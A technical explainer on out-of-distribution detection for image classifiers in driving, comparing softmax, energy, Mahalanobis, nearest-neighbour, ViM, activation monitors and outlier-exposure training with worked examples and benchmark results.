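A guard has to settle whether an object belongs to any known class, while softmax is about which known class it is. The two are connected by a rule of probability:

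P(cyclist | image) = P(cyclist | image, some known class) × P(some known class | image)

Softmax estimates the first factor on the right but not the second. If the first is 0.999 for the horse and the second is 0.02, the probability that the object is a cyclist is about 2%.

*Generalized ODIN* gives the network a separate output intended to estimate the second factor. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simpler change that replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all the outputs can be low at once. But without outliers in training, the "cyclist" output learns only to tell cyclists from pedestrians and cars, and a horse with its rider may be on the cyclist side of that boundary.

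Calibration makes a classifier's confidence match how often it is right, so that about 95% of the images given a confidence of 95% are classified correctly. Engineers often calibrate a classifier by adjusting the temperature T on held-out ID images. If the right value is T = 2, the familiar cyclist and the unfamiliar object in the table both get a confidence of 95%. That figure is now accurate for familiar images, so calibration has corrected the classifier's confidence about which known class they belong to.

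The held-out images contain no unknown objects, so they cannot show how often such objects produce the same output. If 1,000 images of familiar objects and 250 images of horses all led to "cyclist, 95%", only 950 of the 1,250 answers would be right, or 76%. The true rate depends on how many horses are on the road, and collecting more ID data would not help estimate that number.

Changing the temperature does not fix the lorry example either. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing every image's gap by the same T leaves the images ranked in the same order. At T = 10, confidence falls to 60% for the real cyclist but only to 99.6% for the lorry. ODIN chooses its temperature specifically to separate ID from OOD images, but Hein and colleagues note that it cannot detect these far-away inputs either.

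Calibration also applies only to class labels, so a network's 95% confidence that an object is a cyclist can be well calibrated even when its distance estimate is wrong, as with the cyclist carrying a ladder.

### How the simple scores compare with newer ones

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) introduces a detector called VNS and compares it with 11 existing ones. VNS measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training data and weights the result by the softmax probabilities. The table gives the average FPR95 for five of the detectors, where lower is better. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

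| Detector | What it uses | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Top probability | 37% | 57% | 60% |
| GEN | Several of the highest probabilities | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| ASH | Logits recomputed from altered features | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from training features | 28% | 56% | 53% |
| VNS | Features and probabilities | 27% | 53% | 39% |

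The oldest score is clearly behind the best on ImageNet, but only a few points behind on CIFAR-100, and it beats ASH on all three datasets. The performance of some newer methods depends heavily on the type of network. For example, two relatives of ASH beat VNS on one of the three ImageNet networks, but not on average. GEN uses only softmax probabilities, yet it closes more than half the gap between maximum softmax probability and VNS on ImageNet. It still could not separate the two images with identical probabilities in the earlier example.

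Pasarkar and Dieng did not test energy or maximum logit, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) included both among the 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. On convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit were most consistently among the best for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data. Scores based on features did better on inputs further from the training data. On transformers, no single type of score led for near-OOD inputs. Scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at catching errors on familiar images for both types of network, which agrees with what Jaeger and colleagues found earlier.

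Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they had been trained. No detector was best for every version. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Engineers who retrain a network to make it more accurate may weaken its guard, so they need to test the guard again.

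In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly included under one of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. People had already confused these objects with known classes, so the images are realistic examples of near-OOD inputs. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors, including maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy. The best combination used distances between features. Its FPR95 was 64.4%, so it accepted most of the unfamiliar images, whereas the Detection premise requires a guard that accepts none of them.

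## Scores based on distance from the training data

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a longer list of numbers, the features. In a network with three classes, it might reduce 2,048 features to three logits, so two very different images can produce the same logits. Distance-based detectors compare an image's features with those of the training images. The horse from behind has the logits of a confidently classified cyclist, but its features may be unlike those of any cyclist in the training set.

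### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as an elliptical cloud of points. Write φ(x) for the features of image x, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

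novelty = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

When the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is computed by squaring each feature's deviation from the class mean, dividing it by that feature's variance, and adding up the results. The detector stores one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes.

Suppose a network has only two features, and cyclists have a mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9. The second point is nevertheless nearer to the mean in ordinary distance. If cyclists follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99. A guard with that threshold accepts the first point and rejects the second.

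Now suppose that horses, a class absent from the training data, have features around (0.5, 0.1). Their squared distance is 0.25/4 + 0.01/0.25, or about 0.10, so the guard accepts them. Only about 5% of cyclists are that close to the mean, so a threshold low enough to reject the horses would also reject the other 95%. As with the logits, training did not require the network to separate horses from cyclists.

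Lee and colleagues justify the choice of Gaussian clouds by a link with softmax. If every class had Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax network might be Gaussian, but this is only suggestive, because other distributions lead to the same form.

Their full method also changes each image slightly, much as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers from SVHN as unknowns, the FPR95 was 67.5% for maximum softmax probability, 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 3.6% for the full method. They tuned the full method on images from the same OOD dataset. Tuning it instead on familiar images altered to deceive the network raised its FPR95 from 9.1% to 43.4% for a CIFAR-100 network with scene photographs from LSUN as unknowns, compared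 with 81.2% for softmax.

Later researchers mostly use only the features just before the logits. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that including earlier layers of an ImageNet network reduced the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.87 to 0.56.

### Relative and normalised versions

A squared Mahalanobis distance includes a contribution from every feature, even those that don't help tell classes apart. Suppose 100 features vary in the same way for cyclists, pedestrians and horses. Together they add about 100 to each object's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 14, so an extra 9 from two useful features is hard to distinguish from this variation.

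Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. About 120 combinations of features separated the two datasets, and the rest mostly added noise. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance MD₀, which they compute from one Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without its labels:

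novelty = min_c ( MD_c(x) − MD₀(x) )

Here MD_c is the squared distance to class c. Useless features contribute almost equally to both terms, so their contributions nearly cancel. The detector has to store a second mean and covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, though maximum softmax probability already reached 0.80. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance scored higher than the relative one, 0.94 against 0.93.

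Subtracting the background distance does not help with the horse at (0.5, 0.1), because the horse is so close to the cyclists' mean that its background distance is almost the same as an average cyclist's.

The length of the feature vector causes a different problem. If features were Gaussian, the vectors of one class would all have nearly the same length, because the random variations of hundreds of features average out. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that in many networks the lengths vary much more than this. Images with short feature vectors then get low novelty scores whether they are familiar or not. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector accepts some of the images that should be easiest to reject.

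Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Normalising the features needs no extra storage. In 17 tests with simple synthetic images on one transformer, where accepting at least 10% of the images counted as failure, the Mahalanobis distance failed 10 and the normalised version failed none. Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalising lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made results worse for three of the networks, two of which already had features with well-behaved lengths. Normalising also discards the length of each feature vector, so (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) become the same point.

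### Nearest neighbours

A class may form more than one cluster. For example, cyclists seen from the left and from the right may form two clusters, with the class mean in an empty region between them. An unfamiliar object that lands on the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even if no training image is near it.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the problem by measuring distance to individual training images. Their own statistical test had rejected the idea that each class has Gaussian features. They normalise the features, sort the training images by distance from the new image, and use the distance to the k-th closest:

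novelty = ‖φ̂(x) − φ̂(x_(k))‖

where x_(k) is that training image. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The detector must store the features of the whole training set, but a random 1% of ImageNet did just as well as all of it, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10. Normalising is essential here too, and leaving it out raised the FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

On an ImageNet network, the average FPR95 was 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results for nearest neighbours varied widely with the kind of unknown, and the guard accepted 11% of texture images but 78% of photographs of places. The ranking of the two methods does not carry over to other networks. On a differently trained network of the same design, and with different test images, Müller and Hein measured 67.8% for nearest neighbours and 49.5% for Mahalanobis.

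Sun and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption, a threshold on the k-th distance gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier for the estimated densities of familiar and OOD inputs. They assume that an OOD input never falls inside the region where familiar features are dense and is equally likely to fall anywhere outside it. This excludes the horse at (0.5, 0.1), which lies where cyclists are densest. The Detection premise is hard to establish because of inputs like this one, and features of known and new classes overlap even in large models.

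### Virtual-logit matching

Wang and colleagues' virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the logits, which show which class an image resembles, with information from the features that the logits lose. It does this by adding an artificial class to the softmax. OpenMax also adds a class, but it computes that class's logit from the other logits, while ViM computes it from the features. ViM has five steps, and engineers carry out the first two in advance.

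1. Shift the features by a fixed offset, so that each logit becomes a simple weighted sum of them. Then find the D main directions of the training features, which together account for most of their size. Wang and colleagues used D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features.
2. For each training image, measure the residual, which is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions. Set α to the average top logit divided by the average residual.
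3. For a new image, measure the residual r(x).
4. Multiply it by α to get the virtual logit.
5. Apply softmax to the real logits and the virtual one together. The probability of the artificial class is the novelty score.

The ranking of images is the same as for

novelty = α · r(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

and the second term, with its minus sign, is the energy score. ViM is therefore energy plus a penalty for features in unusual directions.

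Suppose the average top logit is 9 and the average residual is 3, so α = 3. The familiar cyclist, with logits of 9, 2 and 1 and an average residual, gets a virtual logit of 9 and a novelty score of 50%. A guard based on energy rated the horse from behind, with logits of 10, 4 and 2, as more familiar than this cyclist. If the horse's residual is 4, its virtual logit is 12 and its novelty score is 88%, so a guard that uses this score can reject it. If its residual is only 3, its novelty score is 27%, and the horse again looks more familiar than the cyclist.

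Wang and colleagues saw the same dependence. On one ImageNet network, the average residual was 8.2 for textures and 4.7 for photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. ViM's FPR95 was 4.7% on the textures and 55.7% on iNaturalist.

The table compares the storage each method needs for a network with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. The last column gives the average FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured over 44 networks and five OOD datasets. Maximum softmax probability averaged 52.7% in the same test.

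| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, one covariance matrix | 6.2 million | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus a background mean and covariance | 10.4 million | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Means and covariance of normalised features | 6.2 million | 34.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of every training image | 2.6 billion, or 26 million for a 1% sample | 48.9% |
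| ViM | Offset, residual directions, α | 2.1 million | 41.9% |

Even the best pairing of network and detector in that test, a large transformer with Mahalanobis++, accepted 17.7% of the OOD images.

### Activation patterns

Researchers in formal verification wanted a monitor whose warnings have a definite meaning. Their monitors enclose the training features in a simple region and warn about any input whose features fall outside it, so a warning always means that the input differs from every training example in some stated way.

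*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each ReLU in a layer near the output is on (positive) or off (zero). For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. It then adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. With γ = 1, storing 1011 also adds 1001. On a new image, the monitor warns if the pattern is missing from the set for the predicted class. In the paper's example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern matches none from the cars in the training data.

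The set of patterns can be enormous, so the monitor stores it as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most affect the decision.

The monitor's usefulness depends on γ. For a stop-sign monitor, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of validation images that triggered a warning from 33% to 4.6%, and raised the share of those warnings that coincided with a misclassification from 10% to 55%. On handwritten digits with γ = 2, the monitor flagged 0.6% of images, and the network had misclassified about a third of them. The network misclassified 1.19% of all images, so the monitor caught only about 16% of the network's errors.

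An on-off pattern contains no information about size. In the two-ReLU network from the previous section, a 1.8-metre cyclist and the 12-metre lorry both turn the same ReLU off and the other on, so this monitor accepts the lorry as a cyclist.

### Boxes around the training features

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the size of each neuron's output. They group the feature vectors of each class into clusters and store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts an image if its features lie in any box of the predicted class. In the lorry example, the second ReLU outputs 0.8 for the cyclist and 11 for the lorry. If the cyclists in the training data range from 1.6 to 2 metres, their box runs from 0.6 to 1 for this neuron, so the monitor rejects the lorry.

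By construction, the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it gives no false warnings once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Engineers can't establish convergence from a finite training set, because it depends on images they have not collected.

A box is a crude shape because it allows any combination of individually normal values. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates this with an outlier that lies within the normal range of each of two neurons but outside the ellipse formed by the training points. A Mahalanobis guard would reject this outlier. Shapes with slanted sides would fit more closely, but *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) kept to boxes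 after a preliminary study of the alternatives, partly because they needed more computation.

If the cyclists' box in the two-feature example runs from −4 to 4 on the first feature and from −1 to 1 on the second, the horse at (0.5, 0.1) is well inside it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may not belong to the class and suggest running another kind of detector in parallel.

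### What the robustness proof covers

A monitor that draws a tight box around the training features can give a warning after a slight change in lighting. Cheng (2020) encountered such warnings with a small vehicle on a laboratory track and built a monitor that provably tolerates small changes, described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*.

The method replaces each training image with a range of images in which every pixel may differ by up to Δ. It calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take over that range. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2p − q) from two pixels, and a training image has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, which gives a value of 0.6. With Δ = 0.05, the value can fall to 2 × 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45 or rise to 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75, so the box must include everything from 0.45 to 0.75. The same calculation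 can start from a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

Cheng's lemma covers monitors built in this way:

If the monitor warns about an input, then no training input is within Δ of it in every pixel.

Equivalently, the monitor accepts every image within Δ of a training image. The lemma doesn't establish that the monitor rejects anything, since a monitor that accepted every image would also satisfy it. It also doesn't establish that the network handles accepted images correctly. If changing a training image by less than Δ makes the network miss a pedestrian, the lemma guarantees that the monitor will give no warning. The proof therefore limits one kind of false alarm, but the Detection premise requires a limit on what the guard accepts.

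On the track, where every warning under normal conditions counted as a false alarm, the new monitor reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten frames a second, that is an average of one every 80 seconds instead of one every 16. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely gave any warning.

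### Why a generative model's likelihood is not a remedy

A generative model learns the probability density of whole images and needs no class labels for training. Rejecting low-density images looks like a direct way to detect novelty without relying on features that a classifier learned for another purpose.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) found that a guard that rejects inputs with low likelihood under a generative model can fail completely. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, so the guard would have rejected familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones.

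A high density doesn't make an image typical. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the region of highest density can be so small that samples almost never fall in it. For example, a model of pure noise could generate images with 3,072 pixel values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, by drawing each value independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 (medium grey) and variance 1. The image with the highest density is uniform grey, at about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density of an ordinary sample. Yet the model would practically never generate it, because the squares of a sample's values add up to 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 78, while those of the grey image add up to 0.

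An input is typical if its log density is close to the average for samples from the model. A typicality test therefore rejects densities that are too high as well as too low, so it would reject the grey image. But it would accept an image with one pixel value at 55.4 and all the others at 0, because 55.4² is about 3,072, even though that image looks nothing like noise either. The test has the same limitation in the Mahalanobis example. Cyclists have an average squared distance of 2, so a new class at (2, 0.5), which has a squared distance of exactly 2, passes both a typicality test and a distance test.

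Density also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a model describes each image by its brightness x, between 0 and 1, and the density is 2x. A dark image with x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has 1.8, so the dark image looks more novel. If the model instead describes the same images by y = x³, the density becomes 2x divided by 3x², the rate at which y changes with x, which gives 2/(3x). The dark image now has a density of 6.7 and the bright one 0.74, so the order is reversed even though the images and their probabilities have not changed. This choice matters in practice for cameras, since ordinary image files already store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

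A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis distance is based on such a ratio, between a Gaussian for one class and a Gaussian for the whole training set. Engineers who use a ratio must choose the background distribution, and a more flexible model is not necessarily better. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with a generative model of the features, using the ratio raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.76 to 0.78, which was still below the 0.81 they got with Gaussians.

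## Training a detector on examples of outliers

No distance-based guard detects a horse whose features fall among those of cyclists. Engineers can train the network to separate the two by adding images of objects outside its known classes to the training set and specifying how the network should respond to them.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on two sets of images at once. One set has labelled images of the known classes, and the other is a large collection of outliers that need no labels. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

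average over familiar images of −log p_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)

Here y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ is a weight, which they set to 0.5 for images. The first term is the usual training objective. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability.

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a sofa probabilities of 98% for cyclist and 1% each for pedestrian and car. The second term of the loss is then 3.08, while equal probabilities would make it log 3, or 1.10. Training to reduce this term therefore lowers the network's confidence on sofas, and a guard can still use the maximum softmax probability.

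For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its makers have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 of these images made almost no difference, but a CIFAR-10 classifier improved clearly when the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30. Familiar images with added noise did not work as outliers because the network learned to recognise the noise.

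These 2018 results made outlier exposure a standard method. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.665 to 0.906 on Places365, averaged over several test collections that the networks had not seen. To catch 95% of the outliers, the CIFAR-10 detector had to reject 34.9% of familiar images before the extra training and 9.5% after.

### An energy margin and a "none of these" class

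Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to the energy score. Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free, so they added a penalty that controls it:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

The penalty pushes the energy of familiar images below m_in and the energy of outliers above m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best limits were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. A familiar image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its limit and adds 3² = 9 to the penalty, and an outlier at −9 is 4 below its limit and adds 4² = 16.

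This training cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure averaged 8.5% and 58.1% in the same tests.

A third option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else and put all the outliers in it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network would then learn. If training uses equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, the ideal probability of "none of these" is

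n(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is the density of familiar images at x and q(x) is the density of the training outliers. Suppose images like the horse are ten times as common among the familiar images, because some cyclists look similar, as among the outliers. The ideal probability is then 1/11, or 9%, and the guard accepts the horse. If engineers add so many horses that such images become 20 times as common among the outliers, it rises to 20/21, or 95%.

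Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that an ideal network trained with an energy margin ranks images in the same order as n(x). Outlier exposure combines n(x) with the classifier's confidence about which known class the image belongs to. Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less effective than outlier exposure, but the difference disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both the same way. The average FPR95 over five experimental settings was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the extra class, and 60.8% for an ordinary classifier.

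### Synthetic outliers

Collecting outliers takes work, and engineers have to check that none of them shows a known class. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead generates outliers from the features of familiar objects. It fits a Gaussian to each class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, draws random points from it, and keeps those with the lowest density. It then trains the network to give these points higher energies than real objects.

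Du and colleagues tested VOS on driving images, using objects from everyday photographs as the unknowns. The FPR95 was 60.1% for the plain energy score, 47.1% for the best earlier method and 44.3% for VOS, with no loss of accuracy on known objects. VOS can't score a horse that the network has missed. It also wouldn't help with the horse at (0.5, 0.1) in the two-feature example, because the synthetic outliers lie at the edge of the cyclists' cloud and the horse is near its centre, where training lowers the energy.

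Hendrycks and colleagues found real outliers more useful than synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, training with synthetic images gave an AUROC of 0.896, and further training with real outliers raised it to 0.972. Researchers are still working on synthetic outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) builds on VOS, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies synthetic outliers to driving.

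### Novelty, or only the outliers in training?

A guard trained to reject sofas and dogs will also reject horses if the network has learned what familiar images have in common, but perhaps not if it has only learned what sofas and dogs look like. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that training on outliers can bias a detector towards the types it has seen. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match near-OOD inputs, and that accommodating them can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

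Some of the original results suggest that networks can learn to reject outliers unlike those they were trained on. A classifier for house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, became better at rejecting emojis and icons, with the AUROC rising from 0.964 to 0.998. But the training barely helped when the unknowns resembled the known classes. For a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, the AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.757.

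Bitterwolf and colleagues show both effects in one experiment. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with outliers from OpenImages, a broad collection of photographs, and measured the FPR95 on OpenImages and on other sources.

| Training | OpenImages (used in training) | Faces | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 63.7% | 76.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
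| Energy margin | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| Extra class | 0.05% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 72.0% |

All three methods generalized well to faces and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are close to those of CIFAR-10, two of them did worse than a network trained without outliers. The extra-class method wrongly accepted only one in 2,000 images from the outlier source used in training, but 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. Scoring images by their highest probability among the known classes, which also reflects the classifier's uncertainty, reduced the 72% to 55%.

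*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* attributes much of the success of outlier exposure on small images to overlap between training and test outliers. Suitable outliers are harder to find for ImageNet networks, whose classes are much more varied. On a difficult set of unseen classes, the AUROC was 0.751 when training used no outliers, 0.756 when it used photographs of places, and 0.726 when it used a broad set of web photographs.

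### Testing on a collection the detector has never seen

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the gain from outliers remains when the collection changes. They used outliers to fit a score to the features of trained classifiers. Because they did not retrain the networks with outliers, their results apply to outlier exposure only by analogy.

Lee and Kang divided the familiar test images and each OOD dataset into halves. In the usual test, they fitted a score on one half of a dataset, such as photographs of textures, and tested it on the other half. In the hold-out test, they fitted the score on halves of all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same texture images. The familiar images were the same both times. The usual test shows whether the score has memorised individual images, but a score that has learned to recognise textures passes it easily.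 They call the difference between the two results inflation.

For comparison they needed a score fitted on no outliers at all, and they introduced one called VarRatio:

novelty = log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed from normalised features. An image looks familiar if it is close to one class and its distances to the classes differ widely. For ImageNet, the table gives the average AUROC over 11 networks and five OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100, it gives the average over six types of network and six OOD datasets.

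| What they fitted using outliers | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, hold-out test | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, hold-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 0.8940 | 0.8941 | 0.8074 | 0.8073 |
| A linear score on 13 summary measurements | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| A linear score on all the features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

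On ImageNet, the linear score on all the features appears to improve on VarRatio by almost 0.10, but the gain is only a quarter as large in the hold-out test. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain of 0.14 becomes a loss of 0.06 in that test, so the engineers would have done better to use no outliers.

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. The FPR95 of the same linear score rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. An engineer who relied on the usual ImageNet test would expect the guard to miss one unfamiliar image in 20, but it would miss about one in three.

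Lee and Kang tuned a single constant, which sets the balance between the nearest distance and the variance, on the dataset that a standard benchmark sets aside for validation. This caused no inflation, but that dataset is also one of the five or six test datasets, so the separation is not complete. When they instead tuned the constant on half of each test dataset, the inflation was 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-100. ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method were originally tuned in this second way, with more than one constant.

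### Where the inflation comes from

The inflation depended much more on whether the input showed which known class an image was near than on the number of fitted parameters. When Lee and Kang increased that number from 13 to 540,000 while keeping the same 13 measurements as input, the hold-out AUROC on ImageNet fell only from 0.902 to 0.898, so ordinary overfitting does not explain these results.

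To test this, they fitted one score to an image's distances from all the classes in a fixed order, and another to the same distances sorted by size. Sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. Inflation fell from 0.083 with the fixed order to 0.031 with sorting on ImageNet, and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100. The fixed order gave more inflation on all 17 networks. In the driving example, a score fitted on horses could learn that objects that differ slightly from a typical cyclist are novel. That rule would catch more horses, but not a tractor that resembles a car.

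For linear scores, the effect has a simple geometry. Let Δ be the displacement from the centre of the familiar features to the centre of a new OOD dataset, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The usual test lets the score point straight along Δ, while the hold-out test makes it point along the average of the others. The loss of separation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

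Suppose familiar features are centred at (0, 0), horses at (3, 1) and the other outliers at (1, 3), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A score fitted on horses separates their centre from the familiar one by √10, or 3.16 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.987. A score fitted on the other outliers separates the same two centres by only 1.90 standard deviations, because the angle θ between the directions from the familiar centre to the two outlier groups has a cosine of 0.6, and the AUROC falls to 0.910. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.975 with the inflation that Lee and Kang measured.

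### Listing the hazards in advance

Engineers could reply that they don't need a detector for every kind of novelty. Many road hazards are predictable, so they can collect images of horses, deer, fallen trees and lost cargo and train the detector on them. The usual test then seems appropriate, since the same kinds of object will appear on the road.

Training on examples of outliers works for a listed hazard, such as horses, if the examples cover its variety, including different poses, distances, weather and cameras. Training on half of a collection and testing on the other half is too easy a test, because both halves may share a camera or a setting. A better test uses photographs of horses that other people took elsewhere. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, which tried an extra class for outliers in images of plant disease, calls the result "an upper bound of sorts", because the method requires engineers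 to know and label the outliers in advance.

Once horses are in the training set, they are a known class. Engineers might as well label their positions too, so that the network can report the distance to a horse instead of only rejecting the image. A test on new photographs of horses then provides evidence for Generalisation, the premise about inputs like the training data, but not about how the network handles objects missing from the training set, such as an overturned trailer.

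Engineers can get some evidence about unlisted hazards by leaving a whole category out of training. They could train on animals and fallen trees, test on trailers, and repeat with each category left out in turn. A longer list seems to help. When Lee and Kang fitted the score on class distances in a fixed order to four other OOD datasets instead of one, its hold-out AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.848 to 0.901 and was still rising. But somebody had to think of every category in such a test, and no general theorem shows that a rule fitted on some outliers will work on others.

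Training on a list of outliers can weaken detection of things not on the list, as it did on CIFAR-100, so engineers may want to keep a second detector fitted without outliers. A guard that requires both detectors to accept an image will reject more of the familiar images. If each detector accepts 95% of familiar images, the pair accepts between 90% and 95%, depending on how often they reject the same images.

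## Novel inputs that resemble the training data

A guard is more likely to reject a sofa on the road than a horse that looks like a cyclist. Near-OOD inputs such as the horse share many features with the known classes. Detectors accept them mainly because training rewards a network for keeping the features that separate its known classes, but not for keeping those that would reveal a new class.

Suppose a network only has to tell cyclists from pedestrians. It could do this using the ratio of each object's length to its height, since a bicycle makes a cyclist about as long as tall. A horse seen from the side has a similar ratio. If the network kept only this ratio, the horse's features would match a cyclist's, even though the image shows four legs and a mane. Any score computed from the ratio would be the same for horses and cyclists, and its AUROC for telling them apart would be about 0.5.

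### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this failure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by training a standard image network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showing it dogs. The network classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The network didn't need to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

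Confidence scores can fail in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

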